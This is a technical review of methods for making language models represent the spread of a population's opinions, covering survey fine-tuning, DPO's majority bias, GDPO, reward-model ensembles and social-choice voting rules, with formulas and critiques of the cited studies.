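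Jo tested whether learning carries over between subjects by training the model on one of eight topics at a time and testing it on the others. Nearly every combination improved on the untrained model. The largest gains were from COVID-19 and politics to trust in institutions, and from technology to the culture surrounding it. Jo attributes this to links between the topics, which is plausible for the largest gains. The general improvement may have a simpler explanation, because training on any subject could teach the model to spread out its answers. Adjusting a single temperature, which adds no knowledge of any topic, produced 5 of the 9 points that fine-tuning gained on held-out questions. Comparing each result with a temperature-adjusted model would separate the two effects.

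Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", where 49 of 100 people said magazines and 4 said road signs. After training on a tenth of the questions, the model's average total variation distance on the test questions was 0.67, an improvement of only 7 points. The share of test questions where none of its 100 sampled answers matched anything people had said fell from about 30% before training to 20%.

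### Side effects on other groups and other tasks

Training a model on a few groups can make it worse for everyone else. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) trained each of two models only on the five demographic groups it represented worst. They used each group's most common answers to questions unrelated to religion, then tested the models on "How important is God in your life?", rated from 1 to 10.

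For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the five target groups were all American, and their Wasserstein distances fell by 16.8% on average. Distances fell by 10.4% for Slovak groups, whose religious views are similar to Americans', but rose by 50.2% for Chinese groups. Over half of the Chinese respondents had answered 1, and training had raised the model's ratings for everyone. Afterwards, the five worst-represented groups were all older Chinese people. The average change across all groups outside the target was small and not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the increase for Chinese groups.

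The other model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, was trained on five Chinese groups and became 13.9% worse on them. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that its size and earlier alignment training caused the decline, but comparing two models isn't enough to separate these factors. The study also covers only one question in three countries, and it doesn't test matching full distributions because it used majority labels for training. It does show why a training set should include the groups whose answers should stay the same.

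Training on survey responses can also change a model's other abilities. After training on OpinionQA, Jo's model was less accurate on most of the reported subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After training on *Family Feud*, it was more accurate, but it ended about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without the punchline. It had learned to stop early from very short training answers, which may account for much of the apparent loss of creativity. Nobody has shown that larger models have the same problems.

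### Questions no survey has asked

Training on many surveys should give a better first guess about a new question than prompting alone, especially if the training data cover related subjects. Suh and colleagues suggest using such guesses to pilot a questionnaire or to decide which groups to recruit in larger numbers, but not to replace respondents. Most of their Pew test questions came from surveys older than the training data, so the results provide little evidence of how well a model predicts opinions that have changed since the training data were collected.

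The model's prediction is least reliable for the share of people who hold a minority view. A prediction of 20% could reflect good evidence for 20% or an average of 10% and 30%, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. These studies report the average distance between the predicted and human distributions, or how often the model gets the top answer right, but not how many minority answers kept their share. Developers can check this by leaving a whole topic out of training, then dividing the model's share for each rare answer on that topic by the human share. If they need the exact figure, they still have to survey people.

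More survey data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to get from 0.096 to 0.07. At Pew's rate of about 20 surveys a year, collecting that much would take more than 60 years, though data from other pollsters could reduce that time.

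A chatbot that matches a population's survey answers won't necessarily express the same range of views in conversation. Jo collected 100 free-text replies to each of eight prompts, including questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare, before and after training a model on OpinionQA. The model became much better at matching the public's multiple-choice answers, but Jo saw no difference in its free-text replies.

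## Training on conflicting preferences

Preference data resemble ordinary chatbot use more than survey answers do, because raters choose between two written responses. But raters often disagree about which response is better, and DPO resolves such disagreements in favour of the majority.

### Why opposed pairs favour the majority

DPO depends on a quantity called the reward margin. For a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r, it is

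m = β ln(π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)) − β ln(π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r))

The margin, m, is positive if training has multiplied the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the probability of the rejected response. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), so it falls as the margin grows.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 30% prefer B to A. If the margin of A over B is m, the margin of B over A is −m, and the average loss is

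−0.7 ln σ(m) − 0.3 ln σ(−m)

Pairs that favour A push the margin m up, and pairs that favour B push it down. At m = 0 every pair pushes equally hard, so m rises because more pairs favour A. As m rises, the minority's pairs push harder and the majority's push less, until the two balance at σ(m) = 0.7, where m is about 0.85. The margin for B, the minority's choice, is then about −0.85.

A balance at 0.7 does not make the model's probabilities proportional. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.85 means the odds of A over B have grown about 4,800-fold. If the two responses started equally likely, the model now chooses B over A about 0.02% of the time. The KL-penalty formula for RLHF gives the same result.

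Yao and colleagues saw this pattern in practice. They separately tracked the margins for pairs whose preferred response expressed the most common view on a question and pairs where it expressed the least common one. As DPO training went on, the majority's margins rose, while the minority's stayed negative and kept falling. They attribute this to the loss terms for opposed pairs offsetting each other. The calculation above suggests that training longer wouldn't help, since the loss is lowest when the minority's margin is negative.

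The effect is easy to predict from their data. They drew the preferred view according to the survey shares and the rejected view at random from the others, so when two views are paired, each is preferred in proportion to its share. They also set β to 0.1, which makes the penalty so weak that, under the KL-penalty formula, nearly every answer to the climate question is "somewhat good".

### How GDPO separates the stance from the response

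Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) splits the task in two. The model first states a stance b, which Yao and colleagues call a belief, and then writes a response that expresses it. The probability of a response y to a question x is

p(y | x) = Σ_b p(b | x) p(y | x, b)

The stance consists of a special token for one of six classes, roughly from least to most agreement, followed by the survey answer in words, such as "very bad job". The first part of the loss trains the model to choose stances at the right rates:

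L_cal = KL(p_θ(b₀ | x) ‖ p\*) − ln p_θ(b | x)

Here p_θ is the model, b₀ is the class token and p\* is the target distribution. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for the stance in the training example. Since the stances in the training data follow the survey shares, both terms train the model to match the population's distribution of stances.

The second part is DPO's loss with the stance of the preferred response, b_c, added to the prompt:

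L_pref = −ln σ(β ln(p_θ(y_c | x, b_c) / p_ref(y_c | x, b_c)) − β ln(p_θ(y_r | x, b_c) / p_ref(y_r | x, b_c)))

GDPO minimises the sum of the two losses. A pair in which a "very bad" response is preferred to a "somewhat good" one now trains the model on what to write after it has chosen "very bad", and the opposite pair trains it on what to write after it has chosen "somewhat good". The model can fit both pairs, and margins rose for majority and minority pairs. The higher margins show that the model writes more suitable text for a given stance, but how often it takes that stance depends on L_cal.

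When Yao and colleagues trained with L_cal and L_pref separately, only L_cal brought the model much closer to the target distribution. The extra computation was small. An epoch (one pass through the data) on GPT-2 Large took 15.5 minutes, compared with 13.3 for DPO.

### What the GDPO tests found

Yao and colleagues took 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa from GlobalOpinionQA. GPT-3.5 rephrased each question in several conversational styles and wrote a response for every answer option. They trained two open models, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion). DPO and GDPO both started from a version of the model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' stances and the survey answers.

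| Country | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States | Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan | Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa | Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

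GDPO improved every model's match to the distribution of views, and DPO worsened it. Dropping "very bad" on the climate question would by itself produce a distance of 0.20, so Pythia, which averages 0.068, can't be losing views of that size on most questions. GPT-2 Large averages about 0.19, which is too high to rule this out. Yao and colleagues report only averages, not how many minority answers kept their share, and the one minority answer they print is too little evidence to tell.

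Pythia's distances are also surprisingly low. A distance of 0.068 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.005, while the divergence for Cao and colleagues' Llama model on new questions was more than 0.2. This may be because rephrasings of the same question ended up in both the training and the test data. If so, the test would mostly measure whether the model had learned the shares it was trained on, rather than whether it could estimate shares for new questions.

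A bigger problem is that the responses often didn't match the stances. Yao and colleagues had a GPT-4o model judge whether each response expressed the stance before it. For the GDPO models, agreement ranged from 46.5% to 62.7%. This was higher than for DPO in all six cases, but roughly four or five responses in ten still failed the check. A user who reads only the response may see a different spread of opinion from the one in the table. Larger models would probably follow their own stances more reliably, but Yao and colleagues didn't train any.

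Yao and colleagues also compared their models with GPT-4o, which scored 0.528 on the US data with five examples in its prompt. They ran it at a temperature of 0, which makes it give the same answer nearly every time, so its poor score is weak evidence of how well it would do with ordinary sampling.

The dialogues were synthetic, but a second test used real text. The model gave a film a rating from 1 to 5, which served as the stance, and then wrote a review to match. The target was the distribution of Amazon ratings for each of 692 films. GDPO again came closest to the target for both models. In the smaller of the two datasets, though, a film has only about 26 reviews on average, so a rating given by 8% of reviewers comes from about two people.

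Yao and colleagues acknowledge that GDPO needs a separate model for each group and data in which every response has a labelled stance. Most preference datasets lack these labels. As a trial, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o infer the beliefs behind 300 comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then condensed those beliefs into 23 statements, such as "Do not promote illegal, harmful, or unethical activities". They didn't train a model on the result. Other methods try to infer the shares from comparisons without labelling stances.

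### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also avoid stance labels by training several reward models that disagree with one another. Some evidence suggests that a single reward model works worst on contested responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' scores with human ratings of 500 pairs of responses. One 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.246 with the human ratings on the full set and 0.108 on the 65% of pairs that divided people most. Part of the drop may reflect noisier human averages on those pairs.

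Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose an ensemble, a set of reward models with weights that add up to one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it:

Σ_j α_j 1[r_j(y₁) > r_j(y₂)] = share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂

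where α_j is the weight of reward model r_j, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. For a 70–30 split, reward models with a total weight of 0.7 should prefer A and the rest should prefer B.

Developers then train a separate policy on each reward model. For every request, the system picks one policy at random according to the weights and returns its response. Even if each policy gives the response its reward model ranks highest nearly 100% of the time, the mixture still produces A 70% of the time. The weak KL penalties that amplify the majority under a single reward model therefore don't amplify it here. The definition fits weak penalties best, because it assumes that each policy follows its reward model's ranking.

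Even with exact preference shares for a single prompt, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard (NP-hard), so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate one by adding one reward model at a time. They train the first model on the share of raters who preferred each response, not on the majority's choice. If that model ranks A above B when only 70% of raters do, it overstates support for A by 0.3. They train the next model on these errors, which pushes it towards B, then readjust each model's weight in the ensemble and repeat. The procedure requires several raters per pair of responses, but no information about who they are or which groups they belong to.

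Halpern and colleagues tested ensembles of up to eight reward models, built from Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single reward model that always sides with the majority, which has a squared error of 0.09 on a 70–30 split. Ensembles of two to four reward models already did better on new prompts, and the gains levelled off at about six. This baseline is weak, since a single reward model can also represent a 70–30 split through the gap between its scores. The advantage of the ensemble is that the split should persist through policy training, but they didn't train the policies to check. Instead, they had the reward models rank sampled responses and found that the rankings differed.

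The data contained little information about the views of small minorities. Two of the datasets averaged four or fewer human raters per pair. If 8% of people hold a view, there is a 72% chance that none of four randomly chosen raters will hold it. In a third dataset, models produced the scores instead of people.

Matching the population's split on every pair also doesn't guarantee a match on first choices, which distributional pluralism requires. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The population splits 50–50 on every pair. An ensemble with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B in equal weights matches all these splits. But its policies would give B half the time, though B is nobody's first choice, and would never give A, the favourite of half the population.

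Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal such preferences, and suggest having raters rank several responses or pick the best of a larger set. Recording who made each choice also helps. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that uses this information to fit a reward function to each annotator, as a weighted mix of a few shared ones. With enough choices from each person, the data from the two populations in the example would differ.

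### Learning a spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, keep a single reward model but have it output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted share of people who prefer a to b is then

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

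where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Either way, a response that half the raters love and half hate should get a wide spread, and one that everyone finds acceptable a narrow spread, even if their means are equal.

The method is designed to detect "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but doesn't appear in the data. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so ordinary preference training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly but hurts the minority a lot. A wide spread in the method's scores would alert the developers to the disagreement, though it wouldn't tell them how often to mention the grants.

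To test detection, Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed comparisons that raters had judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than hidden context. With the normal version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the mixture. The method therefore detected an unlabelled conflict, but one between instructions, not between groups of people.

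The spreads are less useful for matching a population because the method treats the scores of two responses as independent. For example, suppose two religious replies to someone who is grieving are identical except that one has a typo. Half of people score the clean reply 1 and the other half score it 0, and everyone takes off 0.1 for the typo, so everyone prefers the clean reply. But if a program draws a score for each reply separately, the one with the typo wins whenever it draws 0.9 and the clean one draws 0, which happens 25% of the time. The spread for each reply is right, but the model doesn't represent that the same people like both. An ensemble avoids this error because each reward model scores both replies.

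Comparisons may not be enough to determine the spreads of the scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) cites earlier work on this problem for normally distributed scores. In the formula above, for example, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, and comparing a single pair of responses can't show which response is the divisive one.

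Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to make reward models more cautious, judging each response by the low end of its range. With the fixed-list version, the reward model scored the harmful response higher on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), down from 32.1%. This is a good use of disagreement for safety, but it works against proportional matching of opinions, because a low-end score penalises any response that some people strongly dislike, however many others would choose it.

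### Which minorities a small ensemble can drop

An ensemble has to represent many people with a few reward models. Halpern and colleagues prove that k reward models are enough for an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). They consider an ensemble made from the preferences of k people picked at random. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share among the k people has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). At least one such ensemble must have an error no larger than the average across all of them.

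With eight reward models, the bound corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 100 models. A low average error also doesn't ensure that small groups are represented. Removing an 8% minority from a perfect ensemble and rescaling the weights changes any share by at most 8 points, so the squared error is at most 0.0064, well below the eight-model bound of 0.031.

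Halpern and colleagues describe how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with a randomly chosen rater, to prevent extreme ones from favouring behaviour that most people would reject. This would remove a harmful reward model, but it might also remove one that accurately represents a small group with unusual views.

A stricter approach guarantees representation to groups above a certain size. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to replace the rankings of n people with k rankings of equal weight. One of its conditions, proportionality for solid coalitions, requires that if at least t × n/k people put the same set of options at the top, in any order, then at least t of the k rankings do so too. Some set of k rankings always meets this condition, and a fast algorithm can find one.

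A group must have at least n/k people to be guaranteed a ranking, so with eight rankings it needs 12.5% of the population. The table applies this rule to first choices on the climate question.

| Answer | Share | Guaranteed out of 8 | Out of 13 | Out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat good | 56% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Somewhat bad | 24% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Very bad | 8% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Very good | 6% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
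| No opinion | 6% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Groups above the threshold can also be underrepresented. "Somewhat bad" has 24% support but is guaranteed only one of the eight rankings, or 12.5%. The rule for first choices leaves three rankings open. If all three went to "somewhat good", the majority would have 87.5% of the rankings.

Allies can help a small group gain representation, but the group's own view may still be left out. The people who chose "somewhat bad" or "very bad" make up 32% of the population. If they all rank those two answers above the rest, two of the eight rankings are guaranteed to start with those answers. Both rankings could still put "somewhat bad" first, in which case critics of the EU would be represented but nobody would express the harshest view.

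A second condition, pairwise proportionality, applies the same thresholds to every pair of options. If at least t × n/k people rank one option above another, at least t of the k rankings must do so. Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that, for every k of 2 or more, this is sometimes impossible once there are at least k + 2 people. This doesn't contradict the 1/(4k) result, which limits the average error and allows large errors on particular pairs. Such cases may be rare, since their example for four people and two rankings has 24 options, and a computer search found none with seven options or fewer.

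The problem disappears when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences over a scale from "very bad" to "very good" may well have this shape. But the threshold of n/k people still applies.

Reward models with unequal weights can do better than these guarantees, because an 8% minority can have its own reward model with a weight of 0.08. This becomes harder when the ensemble has to cover many topics. Suppose 8% of people hold a minority view on immigration, a different 8% on religion and another 8% on diet. One reward model with a weight of 0.08 could represent all three views, and the ensemble would match the population on each topic. But it would represent the three minorities as a single group that holds all three views, when nobody in the population does.

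## Estimating group shares from pairwise comparisons

GDPO needs a stance label for every response, and ensembles of reward models need several raters for each pair. Many preference datasets have neither and record only that an anonymous rater preferred one response to another. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how closely a model can match a population from such data alone. It treats training as an election in which the responses are candidates and the raters are voters.

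### The voting rules behind preference training

Under ideal conditions, a reward model ranks responses by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. A response's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to each of its rivals. Reward training follows this rule because the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when, for every response y_i,

Σ_j σ(r(y_i) − r(y_j)) = Σ_j P(y_i ≻ y_j)

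where P(y_i ≻ y_j) is the share of people who prefer y_i to y_j. The left side adds up the support that the reward model predicts for the response against each rival, and the right side adds up its actual support. Raising a response's reward raises its predicted support against every rival, so the response with the most actual support must have the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this applies to RLHF. Without a KL penalty, the trained model always gives the response with the highest Borda score.

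That response may be the favourite of very few people. Suppose 45% of people rank three responses A, B, C and another 45% rank them C, B, A. The remaining 10% put B first and split evenly over whether A or C comes second. B then beats both A and C by 55 to 45, while A and C tie. B has the highest Borda score, so the model always gives B, and the favourites of 90% of people never appear. Here the bias favours a compromise, not the largest group. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that the Borda rule rewards bland responses over distinctive ones.

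The scores also depend on which responses are in the pool. If 60% of people prefer A to B, A scores 60% and B scores 40%. Suppose we add a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B. A still averages 60%, but B overtakes it with an average of 70%, because B gets 40% against A and 100% against the paraphrase. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

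Real reward models can deviate further from the Borda rule because they score every response with one shared set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model whose scores are a weighted sum of a response's features can rank response B above response A even when every rater prefers A.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes training on comparisons between responses instead of giving each response a single score. A preference model estimates how many people would prefer one policy's response to another's. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the solution is a known voting rule, the maximal lottery.

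A response that beats every other by a majority is called the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always selects it. In the example above, that is B again. The lottery normally mixes responses only when majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Even then, the probabilities depend on the margins of victory, not on how many people like each response best. With only two responses, both rules reduce to majority rule, so a 51–49 split becomes 100–0.

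### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship is the rule that matches first choices exactly. For each request, it picks one person at random, with an equal chance for everyone, and gives that person's favourite response. A response that 8% of people like best therefore appears 8% of the time.

Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because a person's ranking matters only if the draw selects them, and then an honest ranking produces their favourite. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove this for models that make many decisions, assuming that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features. They also prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as the lottery, exactly or as closely as developers like. But that benefit is an average over all requests, so the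 model may not give each answer at the right rate on a particular question.

### Why comparisons can't reveal first choices

To apply random dictatorship, developers need to know people's first choices, which they can't learn from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect. In the earlier population, half of people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 in a second population where all six possible orders are equally common, because each response in a pair ranks above the other in three of the six orders. Yet B is no one's first choice in the first population and is the first choice of a third of people in the second.

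The first-choice shares are 50% each for A and C and zero for B in one population, and a third for each response in the other. A method that uses only the pairwise splits has to produce the same policy for both populations, so it must be wrong for at least one.

This can happen without any ties. Kim and colleagues compare a population evenly divided among the rankings ABC, BAC and CAB with one in which two thirds hold the ranking ABC and one third hold CBA. In both populations, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C and two thirds prefer B to C. Yet a third of the first population ranks B first, while nobody in the second does.

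Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a reward model's scores can be turned into estimates of group shares, but the assumption picks one of many populations that fit the data. If people's preferences don't follow it, collecting more comparisons won't correct the estimates.

Longer rankings don't fully solve the problem either. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, consider a researcher who knows exactly how a population ranks every set that leaves out one option. They prove that this may not be enough to find the option with the most first choices. For example, divide a population into four equal groups:

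- one ranks A first and B second, with C and D below them in either order
- one ranks C, B, A, D
- one ranks D, B, A, C
- one ranks C and D on top in either order, then A, then B.

A is the favourite of 25% of people and B of nobody. Swapping A and B in every ranking exchanges those shares, but leaves each ranking of any three options as common as before. The swap affects fewer first choices as options are added to this construction. With ten options, it changes only about 0.4% of them, so a method could fail to find the exact winner and still estimate the shares closely.

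Developers could tell the first two populations apart by recording which answers came from the same person. If half of people rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, whereas only a third of those who prefer A to B also prefer B to C if all six orders are equally common. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three responses, reveal the mix of preferences. If there are only a few options, developers can ask people to pick their favourite from the full list, as opinion surveys do.

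### Using each response's worst result

Although comparisons can't determine first-choice shares, they do limit them. If 20% of people like a response best, it must get at least 20% support against every rival. A response that gets only 15% against some rival therefore can't be the favourite of more than 15%. If w_i is the share of people who like response y_i best, then

w_i ≤ u_i

where u_i is the response's lowest share of support against any rival. Kim and colleagues make the policy proportional to these upper limits:

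π(y_i) = u_i / Σ_j u_j

If people split 50–50 on every pair among three responses, each u is 50% and each response gets a third of the probability. These shares are exactly right if all six rankings are equally common. But if half of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, then A and C each get a third instead of half, and B gets a third although nobody ranks it first.

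The method does much better on the climate question. This calculation leaves out people with no opinion and assumes that everyone likes an answer less the further it is from their own. Only the people who chose "very bad" then prefer it to "somewhat bad", so the u for "very bad" equals its share, 8.5%. "Somewhat bad" does worst against "somewhat good", where it gets the critics' combined support of 34%.

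| Answer | First-choice share | Worst pairwise result, u | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Somewhat good | 59.6% | 66.0% | 57.4% |
| Somewhat bad | 25.5% | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| Very bad | 8.5% | 8.5% | 7.4% |

Both small groups keep 87% of their share, which follows from a general lower bound on the proportionality level, alpha. Alpha is the smallest ratio, across all responses, of a response's probability to its first-choice share. Since w_i never exceeds u_i, alpha is at least 1/Σu. On the climate question, the u values add up to 1.149, so alpha is at least 0.87. Developers can calculate this bound from the comparisons without knowing who belongs to which group.

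With two responses, the u values add up to 1 and the match is exact. The guarantee usually weakens as the number of responses grows. In simulations by Kim and colleagues with 20 options and 1,000 varied rankings, the guarantee averaged 0.336, meaning that each group was guaranteed, on average, about a third of its proportional share.

No method based only on pairwise splits can guarantee an alpha above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of options. If every pair splits 50–50, any policy the method chooses gives some option a probability of at most 1/M. The same splits would arise if half of people ranked that option first and half ranked it last, with all the other options equally popular. The option should then get a probability of 1/2 but gets at most 1/M, a ratio of at most 2/M. This limit is two thirds for three options, as in the example, and a tenth for 20.

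Paraphrases are a problem for this method too, because it works with responses rather than views. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the pool contains two equally good versions of B. The u values are 60% for A and 40% for each version of B, so the policy gives A 43% and the minority's view 57%. With ten versions of B, the minority's view would get 87%. Because A gets less than its 60%, alpha falls to 0.71 with two versions of B and to 0.22 with ten. Developers who want to match views in free text would therefore have to group responses by view first.

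### What a group can gain by lying

A population-matching method would be easy to abuse if a small group could enlarge its share by misreporting its preferences. Kim and colleagues give an example in which 30% of people rank three options A, B, C, while 45% rank them B, A, C and 25% rank them C, A, B. B's supporters then falsely claim to prefer C to A. The table shows the resulting probabilities of A, B and C under each rule, with no KL penalty.

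| Rule | Honest answers | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF (Borda) | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Nash learning (maximal lottery) | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 44%, 36%, 20% | 30%, 45%, 25% |
| Random dictatorship | 30%, 45%, 25% | 30%, 45%, 25% |

Under RLHF, B's supporters gain complete control by lying. Under the new method, the lie raises B from 36% to 45%, which happens to be its true share. Honest answers had favoured A, a common second choice, over B, although more people ranked B first.

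In general, lying can't raise the probability of a group's favourite above u/(u + 1 − w), where w is the group's share and u is the favourite's worst result against any rival when everyone is honest. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler limit, (1 + w)/2, but it is very loose for small groups. For an 8% minority whose favourite has a u of 10%, the simpler limit is 54% and the more exact one is 9.8%. A small group can therefore gain a lot only if its favourite already does well against every rival.

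### Proportional shares or the majority's choice

A model that always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one cannot also guarantee every group some positive fraction of its share, whatever data the developers collect. If people split 60–40 between two responses, the model gives the majority's response 100% of the time. The minority's response gets 0% instead of 40%, so alpha, the guaranteed fraction, is zero.

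Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves between the two goals:

π(y_i) ∝ u_i exp(s u_i)

where s controls how strongly the policy favours responses with a high u. (They call it β, but it is not the KL penalty's β.) At s = 0 this is the original method. At s = 10, a 60–40 split becomes about 92–8. As s grows without limit, the policy settles on the response with the highest u. If there is a Condorcet winner, it will be that response, because its u is above 50% and every other response's is below.

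They tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film-rating dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons and calculated a policy for recommending films. The win rate is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the recommended film to one picked at random from the 20.

| Method | Win rate | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
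| New method, most proportional setting | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| New method, most majority-oriented setting | 0.778 | 0 |

At its most proportional setting, the new method gave every film a probability of at least about half its first-choice share, better than the guaranteed ratio of about 0.26 calculated from the average u of 0.189. However, this setting greatly lowered its win rate, to only about 0.1 above that of random recommendations. When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite film gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the new method at s = 1.

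This is good evidence that the formula works when there are few options and plenty of comparisons. Each pair of films had about 526 comparisons, so the standard error of each split was around 2 points. The guarantee assumes exact splits, so sparser data would weaken it. Because u is the lowest of many estimates, random errors tend to make it too low, and it can then fall below a group's true share.

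### Tests on a language model

A language model can produce too many responses to compare them all, so Kim and colleagues train it in two steps. It first learns to identify which rival response does best against a given response, which provides an estimate of u. It then learns a policy from those estimates, with a KL penalty to stop it drifting too far from the original model. This takes about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO.

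They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on three tasks. The first had ten versions of the question "What is your favorite color?", ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated raters. The other two used 52,000 instructions, each with a pair of contrasting responses written by GPT-4.1. In one task, the first response suited a primary-school pupil and the second a PhD student. In the other, the first was friendly and the second unfriendly. In both tasks, 80% of the simulated population preferred the first kind of response. The table compares the new method at s = 0 with DPO. The win rate is now measured against the original model, and the last column gives the alpha of a policy that chooses among the colours or styles at random.

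| Task | New method: win rate | New method: alpha | DPO: win rate | DPO: alpha | Random choice: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.616 | 0.088 | 0.857 | 0.000 | at least 0.1 |
| Expertise | 0.761 | 0.143 | 0.770 | 0.132 | 0.625 |
| Style | 0.840 | 0.501 | 0.848 | 0.379 | 0.625 |

The new method had a higher alpha than DPO on every task, though the difference on expertise was tiny. The bigger problem is that random choice would have done better on all three. Picking colours at random gives each one 10%, so alpha would be at least 0.1 even if everyone had the same favourite. For an 80–20 split, choosing each style half the time gives the majority 62.5% of its proportional share and the minority more than its share. Random choice gets these high scores despite being a poor way to match a population, so alpha needs to be reported with a measure such as total variation distance. But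 a trained model that scores lower than random choice still leaves some group badly underrepresented.

Expertise and style each have only two kinds of response, so the formula should match the population exactly and give an alpha of 1. Missing information therefore can't explain the shortfall on either. If the minority was the group that fell short on style, its preferred responses appeared about 10% of the time instead of 20%, compared with about 8% under DPO. The shortfall could come from the training, since each instruction had only one comparison, or from the measurement.

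The measurement was weak because GPT-4.1 had to give each of the trained model's responses one of two labels, so even a neutral reply counted as friendly or unfriendly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these labels added noise and describe measuring proportionality in language models as an open problem. The colour test avoided the classifier by reading probabilities directly from the model, but its raters were simulated too. None of the three tasks measured whether a real minority's views appeared in a model's replies in proportion to the minority's share of the population.

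## Combining group predictions by population share

Anonymous comparisons can't show how many people hold each view, but a census gives the sizes of many groups. Developers can use a language model to predict each group's answers separately, then mix the predictions in proportion to group size. Wu and Bodhwani use the same rule to combine survey results from real groups. The weights stay outside the model, so training can't shift them towards the majority. However, the model may still predict only the most common view within each group.

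### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) developed an early form of this idea for programs that decide whether an online comment is toxic. Such programs usually learn from the majority verdict of the people who labelled the training data. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. A forum moderator then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly between four ethnic groups. The program draws matching labellers at random and predicts their ratings, repeats this several times, and combines the results into one verdict.

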